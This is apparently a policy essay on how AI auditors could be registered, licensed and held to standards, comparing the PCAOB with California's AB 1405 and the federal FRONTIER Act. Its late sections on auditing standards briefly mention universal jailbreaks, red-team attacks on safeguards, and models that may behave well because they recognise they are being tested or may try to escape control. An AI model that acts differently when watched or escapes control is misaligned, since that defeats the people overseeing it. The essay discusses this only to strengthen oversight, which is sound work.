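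The PCAOB starts reviewing a firm's application only after the firm has paid the fee. According to the PCAOB's *Application Fees*, the fee is $500 for a firm with fewer than 50 listed clients, $3,000 for 50 to 100, $29,000 for 101 to 1,000, and $390,000 for more than 1,000.

The PCAOB approves an application if doing so is consistent with protecting investors and with the public interest in informative, accurate and independent audit reports. In practice, the firms it has rejected had usually done something wrong already. It rejected Ernst & Young's Middle East firm in 2020, KPMG Audit SRL in 2022 and CNGSN and Associates in 2023 after each had done audit work without the required registration. A rejected firm can ask the SEC to review the decision, as it could with a disciplinary penalty.

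Once registered, the firm files an annual report on Form 2 that lists the audit reports it issued, breaks down the fees from its audit clients by type of service, and gives its offices and staff numbers. Between annual reports, it must file a special report if certain events occur, such as new legal proceedings against the firm. The PCAOB's *Annual Fee* sets the yearly charge at $500 for most firms. Those with more than 200 listed clients and 1,000 staff pay $25,000, and those with more than 500 clients and 10,000 staff pay $100,000.

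A registered firm may sign audit reports on listed companies and broker-dealers. That work is subject to the PCAOB's standards, inspections and penalties. The rest of the firm's business, such as tax advice or audits of private companies, stays outside the board's authority.

### Registration as advertising

A PCAOB board member compared registration to a driver's licence, which you need in order to drive but which does not prove that you drive well, or at all. *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (Accounting Today, 2026) reports that 863 of the 1,444 firms registered at the end of 2025 did no work that required registration. The share was 53 per cent among American firms and 66 per cent among foreign ones.

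Some of these firms hope to win a listed client later. Others register because a contract or another regulator's rule requires it. The SEC, for example, requires some investment advisers to hire a PCAOB-registered accountant for a yearly surprise check of client assets, although the PCAOB does not oversee those checks. Some firms also think registration makes them look good, and the PCAOB found firms describing it on their websites as a "seal of approval" and a "mark of excellence". But a newly approved firm has typically never audited a listed company, because the law did not allow it to before it registered.

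Claims of registration can do harm when a firm attaches them to work that nobody inspects. *Chair Williams' Statement on the Proposal of a New Rule* gives the example of proof-of-reserves reports, which cryptocurrency companies commission to show that they hold enough assets to repay their customers. Some of the accountants who issued these reports were registered with the PCAOB. In 2023, the PCAOB's investor advocate warned the public that such reports are not audits and provide no meaningful assurance.

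AI auditors could easily create the same confusion. Suppose a firm registers to check whether developers follow their safety frameworks, then sells a start-up a quick test of its chatbot. The start-up's customers see a report from a "registered AI auditor" and cannot tell that the registration does not cover the test.

### Rule 2400 and the firms that stopped replying

In February 2024 the PCAOB proposed two remedies together. One, Rule 2400, would have prohibited a firm and its staff from misleading clients or the public about the firm's registration, or about how much of its work the PCAOB oversees. The rule would have barred firms from suggesting that the board endorsed them. A firm that had done no covered audit work for three years could have mentioned its registration only alongside a prominent statement that none of its current services were subject to PCAOB oversight. A firm that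 mentioned its registration in a proof-of-reserves report would have had to add that the PCAOB had no jurisdiction over that report.

A statement would have broken the rule if a reasonable client would have found the false or missing fact significant. The board would not have had to prove that the firm meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. The board could also have held past claims against a firm that applied to register.

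The other proposal dealt with firms that had stopped filing reports and paying fees. Eighty-seven firms did neither in 2022 or 2023. PCAOB staff believed that some were one-person practices whose owner had died, and that others were defunct or small foreign firms nobody could reach. The board could remove a firm only if the firm applied to withdraw or the board took disciplinary proceedings against it, and neither works well for a firm that no longer exists. The Federal Register's *Order Granting Approval on Constructive Requests To Withdraw From Registration* (2025) notes that 13 firms had filed and paid nothing for 14 years in a row.

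In November 2024 the PCAOB adopted only the removal procedure, not Rule 2400 (PCAOB, 2024). The board has since changed its chair, and in September 2026 it revised its rulemaking agenda after its first public consultation (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*). Rule 2400 may therefore never take effect. When the board proposed the rule, the only specific limit on advertising registration applied to firms that had asked to withdraw, which must disclose that request whenever they mention their registration.

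In January 2025, the SEC approved a procedure for removing inactive firms from the PCAOB's register. If a firm neither files a report nor pays its fee for two consecutive years, the PCAOB can now treat this as a request to withdraw. It sends the firm a notice and publishes it, and the firm has 60 days to object. The firm can stop the process by email, even if it still owes fees and reports. Removal does not count as a penalty, and a removed firm can still do minor work on other firms' audits.

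According to its *All Auditor Updates*, the PCAOB sent the first notices to 97 firms on 6 November 2026. That is about one in fifteen of the firms registered at the end of 2025. The 60 days do not run out until early January 2027 and the board has not yet revoked any of these registrations, although O'Bannon (2026), in *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*, calls this the largest mass revocation in the board's history. The board took more than twenty years to get a simple way of removing defunct firms from its list. A registry of AI auditors could avoid this problem by making registrations expire unless auditors renew them.

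### California's registry

California's AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026 (Chapter 178, Statutes of 2026). It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor who checks whether a developer follows the safety framework it must publish under California's frontier AI law would probably need to register, but one who measures a model's skill at laboratory biology for the developer's own information probably would not. Much of the testing that METR and Apollo now do might therefore fall outside the registry.

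An applicant gives its name and contact details, the California laws under which it audits, any certifications it holds, and a description of its services in no more than 500 words. It also submits a standard operating procedure that refers to the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable. It may redact trade secrets. The agency charges an annual fee to cover its costs, gives the auditor a number and publishes the information. The law does not require the agency to test the auditor's competence, and lists no grounds for refusing an application.

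The drafters anticipated the "seal of approval" problem and required the agency's website to state prominently that registration is not a recommendation or endorsement by the state. But the law also requires auditors to display their registration number on every advertisement for covered audits, and it doesn't require the disclaimer to appear there. Customers are more likely to see the advertisement than the agency's website, so the number may give the impression of official approval that the PCAOB wanted to prevent with Rule 2400.

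Most of the law's substance lies in its rules for auditors once they have registered. Their reports must describe anything within the scope of the audit that they did not assess, and any material gaps in the access they received. They must keep the evidence behind their results for ten years. They must also follow several rules on conflicts of interest:

- The auditor may not take an audit if it has a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable payment for the audit does not count.
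- It may not audit a system or control that it helped to design, build or run.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the auditee while working on its audit.
- Nobody who worked for the auditee in the past 12 months may audit the matters they were responsible for there.

An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law allows an auditor to apply for a job with the developer days after signing a favourable report. This is a serious weakness because developers compete for the same few specialists.

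Licensed accountants must register too, but those who follow California's accountancy law and the AICPA's professional code and standards automatically satisfy the conflict rules above. They also automatically satisfy the rule that an audit team must have the expertise its subject requires. The AICPA's code requires professional competence, but it was written for accountants in general, so an accounting firm could formally comply with a team that had never tried to get past a model's safeguards.

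Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate, and a violation is grounds for removal from the registry and for referral to the attorney general. Before removing an auditor, the agency must explain why in writing and give the auditor a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. If the auditor is a licensed accountant, the state's Board of Accountancy investigates instead and reports back to the agency.

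The registry's main weakness is that investigations begin with complaints. The PCAOB can inspect an audit that nobody has complained about. In California, somebody has to notice that an audit was poor, and the public usually sees too little of it to tell. The developer sees the whole report but has no reason to complain about an auditor who was too lenient. Complaints would therefore have to come mostly from the auditor's own employees, so the law's ban on silencing or punishing staff who report violations may turn out to be its most useful provision. The agency could also do more by regulation, since the law lets it adopt further professional standards on independence and competence.

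### The federal licence

The FRONTIER Act would create a licence for an "independent verification organisation", or IVO. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, with three Democrats and two other Republicans as sponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone version of part of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It has not become law. The last step recorded in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced.

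The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two kinds of audit, only one of which needs a licensed auditor. The act defines a "large" frontier developer as one that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Such a developer would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework, much as Illinois will require. This auditor would need experience with specialists in the safety of frontier models, but no licence.

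A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain an IVO to judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions were good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Judging this is much harder than checking whether a company kept its promises, and financial auditors don't have to make any comparable judgment.

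An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences, with advice from expert panels on particular risks. Each applicant would submit a plan that sets out:

- the benchmarks, technologies and methods it would use to assess a developer;
- how it would recommend corrections and check that the developer made them;
- how it would keep its methods up to date as models change;
- the qualifications of its staff, and any subcontractors it would use.

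The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that every part of the plan was adequate and that the applicant had shown that it was independent of the AI industry. This independence test is much broader than California's, which concerns the auditor's relationship with each auditee. IVOs would also have to report their funding sources and review their staff and leaders for conflicts of interest.

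An IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw it. The developer would have 14 days to describe its planned response, and the IVO would have another seven to give an opinion on whether it was adequate. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could order the developer to stop using the model.

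Developers would have to give the IVO unredacted material, and the IVO's report would disclose any serious limits on its access. Developers could redact the public version, but federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge a redaction, and the Under Secretary would decide whether it was justified. METR has no such appeal under its agreement with Anthropic.

The bill's rules on records are its closest equivalent to the PCAOB's inspections. The IVO and the developer would keep each report and its supporting materials for at least five years, half as long as in California, and give the Under Secretary and the attorney general access on request. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. That would allow re-performance, in which a different auditor repeats the original tests with the same access.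 But the bill does not require a different IVO to do the work, and an auditor has little incentive to discover its own mistakes. It also does not require the Under Secretary to review files regularly, so an IVO could keep its licence for years without anyone examining its files.

### Losing the licence, and immunity from lawsuits

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence after finding any of the following:

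- its plan was materially misleading or inaccurate;
- it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work;
- a change had compromised its independence from the industry;
- advances in technology had made its methods obsolete;
- it had failed to meet its other obligations under the bill;
- models it had verified did not reach an acceptable level of protection against catastrophic risk.

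Under the last ground, an auditor is judged by what happens to the model. The PCAOB judges an audit by whether the auditor gathered enough evidence at the time, and does not find it deficient merely because the accounts later proved false. An IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and that the developer had failed to make them. An IVO that worked carefully but missed a danger nobody had foreseen would therefore lose its licence. This would give IVOs a strong reason to list every conceivable weakness, and a report with 200 warnings can be very hard to use.

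The bill includes almost no other penalties. It sets no fines for IVOs, though developers would face fines of up to $1 million a day for obstructing an assessment.

The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophe involving a model they assessed while licensed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence in a federal court. An IVO that followed the bill and the government's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct as a matter of law. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue, even if the IVO had deliberately falsified its report.

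Some protection makes sense because a nonprofit with twenty staff could not pay damages for a disaster on that scale and might not find an insurer willing to cover it. Without immunity, the work might go only to large firms, or to nobody. But investors' power to sue is one of the main pressures on financial auditors to be careful, and the bill would remove the equivalent pressure on AI auditors without adding regular inspections to replace it. A cap on damages that excluded auditors who falsified their reports would have dealt with the insurance problem while preserving more of that pressure.

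The bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as third-party audits of catastrophic risk. That would probably override Illinois's upcoming audit requirement. AB 1405 might survive because its duties fall on auditors, but auditors would have fewer audits to do under state law.

### One applicant under three systems

A nonprofit that tests AI models for biological and cyber risks might have ten staff and get half its budget from a grant by the founder of an AI company, who still runs the company. One of the ten might have left that company's safety team eight months earlier.

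The PCAOB registers only accounting firms, but a board for AI auditors could copy its rules. If it did, a group funded by a grant from a company's founder would pay $500, submit its forms and very probably be registered, since none of its staff has a disciplinary record. The grant might not appear on the application, which covers fees from clients but not gifts from individuals. The grant would matter once the group took on an audit. Independence rules like those for accountants would probably bar the group from auditing the founder's company but allow it to audit others. An inspector might later check whether it had complied.

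In California the group would register just as easily. Before each audit it would have to decide for itself whether the grant could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. The exception for reasonable payment would not help, because the grant is not a fee for an audit. The group should clearly refuse to audit the founder's company. Whether it should audit a competitor is less clear, since the founder would benefit from a harsh report. The former safety employee could not audit their own old work, but that rule would not disqualify the other nine. The agency would learn of any misjudgment only if somebody complained.

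Under the federal bill, the group would have to disclose the grant at the start and show that it was independent of the whole industry. The bill does not say how much industry money is too much. The Under Secretary would decide that by regulation, and a group that got half its budget from one founder could well fail to qualify. An IVO funded entirely by developers' fees would hardly be less dependent on the industry than this group is.

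Even without the grant, the ten people would struggle to write an adequate plan, because they know biology and cybersecurity but an IVO must also assess company governance and the danger of a model escaping its developer's control. They could hire subcontractors and remain responsible for the whole assessment, or become a subcontractor to a larger IVO. The grant would still count against them in the second case, because the bill applies the same conflict rules to subcontractors. Auditing whether a large developer had followed its framework would be easier and requires no licence. The bill bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, but it is unclear whether a personal gift from the founder would count.

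### Open entry or a test of competence

The case for open entry is strongest while a field is new. A licensing official has to decide which methods are adequate, and may favour familiar or well-documented methods over better ones that a small group has just invented. Raji and colleagues' doubts about occupational licensing also apply here.

Regulators also cannot rely much on past performance when they license auditors. Only registered firms may audit listed companies, so the PCAOB approves firms that have never done so, and the first IVOs would also lack a track record. The FRONTIER Act therefore has the government judge a written plan. A plan shows whether an applicant understands the job, but it is weaker evidence of whether the applicant will stand up to a developer that disputes the findings a week before a launch. A large consulting firm can also produce a better-looking plan than a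 small laboratory, whether or not its tests are better.

Open entry is risky, however, because a developer that chooses its own auditor may prefer a bad one. Most patients, by contrast, would at least try to find a good doctor even if doctors were unlicensed. With no test at entry, one lenient auditor could take a large share of the market, and careful auditors would have to lower their standards or lose clients. The PCAOB's easy registration makes sense only because inspections follow, but California has copied the registration without the inspections.

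Those inspections can come late. The PCAOB must inspect a firm with up to 100 listed clients only once every three years, and a frontier developer might release several generations of models in that time. But a board for AI auditors would have far fewer firms to cover. The PCAOB has about 580 registered firms that do work it oversees, and it inspected over 200 firms in 2025. If a dozen organisations audited frontier developers, a board could admit all of them under lenient requirements and inspect each one's first audit within months. It would then be judging real work, and could identify a poor auditor after it had audited only one developer.

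A shortage of auditors makes strict licensing hard to operate. The FRONTIER Act would therefore not require very large developers to retain an IVO until a year after the government first licensed one with the capacity to take on work. This avoids requiring an audit that nobody is qualified to perform, but it also means that an Under Secretary who disliked the requirement could postpone it indefinitely by licensing nobody. Congress would at least learn of a delay, because the bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others out.

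Virginia's HB 797 is more cautious and provides for a study of licensing. Such a study could usefully count the organisations able to do each kind of assessment, because the right entry test depends on that number. If only two organisations can do an assessment, refusing one a licence would leave developers with a single supplier, which could charge what it liked.

The FRONTIER Act's division of work would partly solve the problem of assessing applicants with no audit record. Checking whether a developer followed its own framework takes less specialised judgement, so an unlicensed newcomer can do it with less risk to the public. When the newcomer applied to do the harder work, a licensing official could examine its files from those audits, which are better evidence than a plan. The bill does not provide for this, but the Under Secretary could do so by regulation.

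## Setting the standards auditors must follow

A register of auditors is of little use until someone decides what a proper audit involves. An inspector who thinks an auditor tested too little needs a written rule to cite. The PCAOB writes such rules for financial audits, but the process is slow. A board for AI auditors would have to write them while people still disagree about how to measure most of AI's dangers.

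### Rules for companies and rules for auditors

Suppose a software company sells a three-year subscription for $3 million and collects all the money in January. Accounting standards determine what the company must report, in this case revenue of about $1 million a year. Auditing standards determine how the auditor must check that figure, for example by reading the contract and asking the customer to confirm its terms. Independence rules determine what the auditor may not do or own. For example, it may not hold the company's shares or have built the billing system that produced the figure.

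FASB writes the accounting standards and the PCAOB writes the auditing standards. The PCAOB, the SEC and Congress each set some of the independence rules.

AI's closest equivalent to an accounting standard is a rule about the developer's own conduct, such as which requests its model must refuse. Under the Illinois Act, each developer writes these rules for itself. A board modelled on the PCAOB would write only auditing standards and independence rules, and would leave the conduct rules to developers. It could tell auditors how to check whether a developer follows its conduct rules without deciding whether those rules are good enough, but no auditing standard can make up for a rule that is too vague to test.

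### How the PCAOB makes a standard

PCAOB staff first study a problem and sometimes publish a paper asking for views. The board then votes on a draft in a public meeting, invites comments, revises the text and votes again. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the standard takes effect only after the SEC publishes it, takes comments and approves it.

QC 1000, the standard on audit firms' quality control systems, requires a firm to identify what could make its audits go wrong, such as partners with too many clients, and to take measures against it. Each year the firm must evaluate whether those measures work and report the result to the PCAOB. The standard went through every stage. The board asked for views in December 2019, proposed a text in November 2022 and adopted it on 13 May 2024. According to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Order Granting Approval of QC 1000* (2024),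 the board filed the standard on 24 May, and the SEC approved it on 9 September. The board's work took more than four years, and the SEC's review took three and a half months.

The standards that QC 1000 replaces are much older. In April 2003 the new board had no standards, so it adopted the accounting profession's as interim standards. This was sensible because audits could not stop while the board wrote better ones. The interim standards had no expiry date, and many lasted two decades. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Order Granting Approval of Auditing Standard 1000* (2024) approved new rules on an auditor's general responsibilities only in August 2024. The interim quality control standards are still in force and will lapse on 15 December 2026, according to FR Tracker, which republishes federal notices. Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, noted in CPA Practice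 Advisor's *SEC Green-Lights New PCAOB Quality Control Standard* that the profession had written them before the board existed. Some come from the rulebook of the AICPA section that ran the old peer reviews, and the PCAOB's list of them includes an "Illustrative Statement of Firm Philosophy".

### The retreat on QC 1000

QC 1000, the PCAOB's quality control standard, was due to take effect on 15 December 2025, but the board postponed it for a year without changing the text (SEC, 2025). Lynn (2026), in *PCAOB to Consider Amendments to Quality Control Standard*, cites a Reuters report that SEC chairman Paul Atkins had pushed for the delay after hearing from audit firms. In June 2026, under a new chairman, the PCAOB proposed to withdraw or soften parts of the standard. It adopted the changes unanimously on 9 September, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB scales back quality control standard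 following audit firm criticism*.

The SEC approved the amendments to QC 1000 on 2 November (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). The standard will still take effect on 15 December 2026 (Prickett, 2026, *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation*), seven years after the PCAOB first asked for views on it.

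The PCAOB (2026) lists nine changes of varying importance. The original text required every registered firm to design a quality control system, including the hundreds that do no work the board oversees. Dropping that requirement harms investors very little. The board also dropped a requirement, described in Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*, that the largest firms employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality control systems. This is a real loss, because the firms with the most listed clients will now evaluate themselves, and inspectors will have to catch any mistakes. A firm that discovers a faulty audit must now look for the same fault in its other audits only if the fault could have made the auditor's conclusion wrong or left it without enough evidence. Firms will keep quality control records for five years instead of seven.

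A new AI board could adopt existing standards on an interim basis, as the PCAOB did in 2003, so that auditors have rules from the start. It should also give each borrowed standard an expiry date, so that a delay in replacing it would leave the board with no standard rather than an old one that suits the firms.

### What an AI board could borrow

The obvious standard for the board to borrow is AEF-1, a standard and checklist for outside evaluations of AI. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published it in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* explains that Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, founded the network and chairs it. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's work, such as disclosing who did the evaluation, what it covered, what access the developer gave and what limits the developer placed on publication. Readers can learn a good deal about an evaluation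 that meets these conditions, but the conditions do not specify how much testing a conclusion needs.

California has not settled the standards for AI auditors either. CalMatters reports that AB 1405, the law that creates the state's registry, requires auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards", but only to the extent that appropriate ones are available. A companion law, SB 813, might have filled this gap. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version would have had a state commission write two sets of standards for AI audits. Minimum standards would have covered whether a system met California law, and advanced standards would have covered whether it went substantially further.

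The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the legislature removed the commission. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, which has until 1 January 2028. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must publish criteria for designating expert auditors as IVOs and procedures for suspending them. It must also convene working groups to help identify standards, and report their findings to the legislature. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency can consult consumer and labour organisations where appropriate, but the law does not reserve places for them in the groups.

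Bringing together engineers from rival companies is a reasonable way to find out which tests work, because each has a reason to expose a test that makes the others look better than they are. But the engineers also all want audits to be cheap, and the safety experts would have to resist that largely on their own. The agency can also ignore the groups' recommendations.

SB 813 does not require anyone to hire an IVO. The main incentive to do so is that a court hearing a claim for harm caused by an AI system must treat an audit that followed an identified standard as relevant, though not conclusive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations, and called the two California laws a small step towards one.

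### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues have made the most developed attempt to define how much work an AI audit requires. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. Accountants already make a simpler distinction between a review, which gives "limited" assurance, and a full audit, which gives "reasonable" assurance.

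| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What could still escape it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, mainly by sending it requests; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Several systems with safeguards removed; samples of training logs; decision records; staff in several departments | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
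| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their internal workings; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with checks on the computer chips and unannounced visits by several separate teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

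At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that it had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. At AAL-3, the auditor could vouch that no undisclosed training run above an agreed size had taken place. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 with arms control in mind, in case the United States and China wanted to verify each other's promises.

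"Frontier AI Auditing" (January 2026) recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It says AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon. It describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

The levels would most help readers of audit reports, who cannot now easily tell three weeks of testing from six months inside the company. But AAL-1 and AAL-2, the two levels that Brundage and colleagues consider practical, are unlikely to catch deliberate deception. Financial auditors must plan their work to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud, so even AAL-2 is weaker than an ordinary financial audit in this respect. The levels also lack detail. Brundage and colleagues describe what an auditor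 at AAL-2 should examine, but leave the oversight body to decide how many tests to repeat and what to do when the results disagree.

### The objection that the methods do not exist

In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal AI law that included yearly independent audits based on common standards. Khan (2026) reviewed it line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She argues that its most important requirements depend on common audit standards and a real pool of qualified auditors, neither of which exists. They also depend on methods, not yet agreed, for measuring a model's ability to help with cyber, chemical or biological attacks, its tendency to escape human control, and how far AI is speeding up its own development.

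She objects that if Congress acted on the blueprint as written, the state rules would disappear before a federal system could replace them. Congress could override state laws in one sentence, while the methods would take years to develop. She cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

OpenAI's blueprint would have a government centre develop the missing measurements with the developers. Khan also worries that this could let companies shape a neutral law through the technical documents it relies on, because whoever defines the benchmark for a danger defines what counts as dangerous. She would let companies contribute expertise but require published methods, independent validation and final authorship by the public body. She adds that government staff might do the assessments faster than a new profession could,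 because there are only about five frontier developers.

Some of this has already changed. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reported that an international network of ten government AI institutes completed its first guidance on good practice in evaluation in July 2026. METR's October assessment of Anthropic also attempted one of the measurements Khan called missing, but doubts about how to interpret its evidence support her view that the science is immature. Her objection is strongest against a law that requires auditors to certify a model as safe, and weaker against a standard for checking one specific claim.

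### A standard for one claim

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that "the model's safeguards block requests for weapons help". An auditing standard would first require the auditor to state which weapons and which products the promise covers, and whether "block" means stopping a plain request or a determined attacker. If the developer has never specified this, the auditor should report that as a finding.

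PCAOB standards require "sufficient appropriate" evidence, where "sufficient" refers to quantity and "appropriate" to relevance and reliability. Evidence the auditor obtains directly generally carries more weight than evidence the company provides. Under an AI version of these standards, a developer's test results would count only after the auditor had repeated some of the tests. When testing safeguards, the auditor would also give the same requests to a copy of the model without them. If that copy cannot give useful help with a weapon, the protected model's failure to help is not evidence that the safeguards work. Subject experts would have to grade the answers, because an answer can begin with a refusal and still explain the procedure later.

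If an auditor draws *n* requests at random and the safeguards block every one, the highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* is about 3/*n*. The true failure rate could still be 1 per cent after 300 blocked requests, and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. If users sent the model 100,000 such requests in a year, the lower rate would still let 100 through. A standard could let auditors choose the sample size but require them to report this upper limit on the failure rate separately for each language and product the claim covers.

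Testing a random sample of requests does not measure how well a model resists attackers, who look for the weakest point and then use it repeatedly. A model that had blocked all 3,000 ordinary requests could still have a universal jailbreak like the one Britain's AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.5. The standard would therefore also require a deliberate attempt to break the safeguards. The audit report would state how many hours the attempt took, how skilled the testers were and what tools they had. No formula turns those hours into a failure rate, and the standard should forbid auditors to imply that one does.

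The auditor's access would need to include enough requests per minute to run the tests, the ability to switch off individual safeguards, and a way to confirm that the tested model is the one customers use. The developer should not watch the tests or train on them. If the developer refused something important, the auditor could not just work around the gap. A financial auditor who cannot get the necessary evidence must qualify the opinion or decline to give one, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse conclusions from an unjustified refusal.

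**Documentation.** The PCAOB requires a file that an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit could understand. For an AI audit the test should be whether such a person, given the same access, could repeat the work. The file would contain:

- the test plan, dated before the first result, and every later change to it;
- the exact version of the model, its settings and the safeguards in operation;
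- each request and answer, with the grader's decision and the reason for any disputed one;
- the failed attacks as well as the successful ones;
- the developer's objections to the draft, and what the auditor changed in response.

Some of those answers might be usable instructions for making a weapon, so the standard would also have to specify where the auditor stores them and who may read them.

An auditor could follow these standards with existing methods, but they would be much less useful for checking a promise such as "the model will not try to escape our control". The auditor has no accepted test to repeat, and a model might behave well because it has recognised that it is being tested. A documentation rule can make the auditor disclose these problems, but it cannot provide a reliable way to measure whether the promise holds.

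### Would the standards be obsolete on arrival?

When the PCAOB first asked for views on quality control in December 2019, OpenAI's most advanced language model was GPT-2, whose stories often became incoherent within a page. A list of approved AI tests from that month would be useless now. Brundage and colleagues call this problem temporal mismatch, because standards take years to change while AI capabilities change within months. They add that once a measurement becomes a target, companies work to improve the measurement instead of reducing the danger. To address this, Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board that keeps issuing guidance. The FRONTIER Act would let each licence applicant propose its own tests.

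The board would do better to write lasting rules about evidence and leave the methods open, which is close to what Brundage and colleagues mean by durable goals and evolving practices. They cite AS 1000, the PCAOB's standard on an auditor's general responsibilities, as a model. The weapons example doesn't specify a benchmark, a model or a type of attack. The rule that an auditor must report the failure rate its sample can rule out would have made sense for GPT-2 and will make sense for future models. Financial auditing offers some evidence that such rules can last. The PCAOB adopted its documentation standard in 2004, when many firms still kept paper files. It has amended the standard since, but has kept the experienced-auditor test through the move to electronic files and automated analysis.

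This reply is only partly convincing. A rule that requires "sufficient" attacks lets the auditor decide what is sufficient, and a developer can look for the auditor who requires the least. Only an inspector familiar with current attacks could tell that an auditor had used last year's. Rules about evidence can also become outdated. A standard might reasonably require auditors to read a model's chain of thought, but this would achieve little if later models stopped reasoning in readable text.

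A board could deal with much of this by separating a binding standard from guidance. The standard would cover evidence, access and documentation, and would go through the slow process of proposal, comment and government approval. Staff guidance would cover current methods and expire after, say, six months unless the staff renewed it. An auditor could depart from the guidance but would have to record why, and an inspector could challenge the reason. The board could begin with documents like the international network's.

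Khan warns that an institution that can revise its own rules is continuously open to influence from the most technically capable party involved. In AI, that party is usually a developer. She would allow binding rules to change only after public comment and with stated reasons. Those protections would not cover short-lived guidance, so the board should at least publish who drafted it.

### Independence rules that would transfer

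Independence rules depend much less on the technology, because shares, fees and job offers affect an AI auditor's judgement in much the same way as an accountant's. But the field of AI auditing is small, which makes it difficult to apply several of the accountants' rules, because they assume that a company can easily find another auditor.

Of the rules for financial auditors, the ban on consulting for audit clients transfers best to AI. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act lists services that auditors may not provide to these clients, including keeping their books, designing their financial systems and acting as their management. California forbids AI auditors to review their own work but has no such list, so an auditor could test a developer's safeguards while selling it unrelated advice worth ten times the audit fee. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator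 Forum with more than 100 signatories, goes further and would bar evaluators who work inside a developer from having other significant commercial business with it. A board would have to define "significant" and decide when a recommendation becomes consulting. California expects auditors to suggest remedies where appropriate. An auditor could safely tell a developer that its filter misses requests in Swahili, but an auditor that wrote the new filter would be testing its own work the following year.

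Rules on rotation are harder to set. The Act requires the partner in charge of an audit and the partner who reviews it to hand over after five years, but the firm may stay indefinitely. The PCAOB consulted in 2011 on requiring companies to change audit firms too, but dropped the idea after heavy opposition. The European Union requires companies to change firms, normally after ten years. Khan names rotation and independent selection as the standard remedies when the auditee pays the auditor. A board for AI auditors could rotate individuals more often than every five years, particularly those who work in a developer's offices alongside its staff. Rotating whole organisations would achieve little if only two can do the work, since they would just exchange clients.

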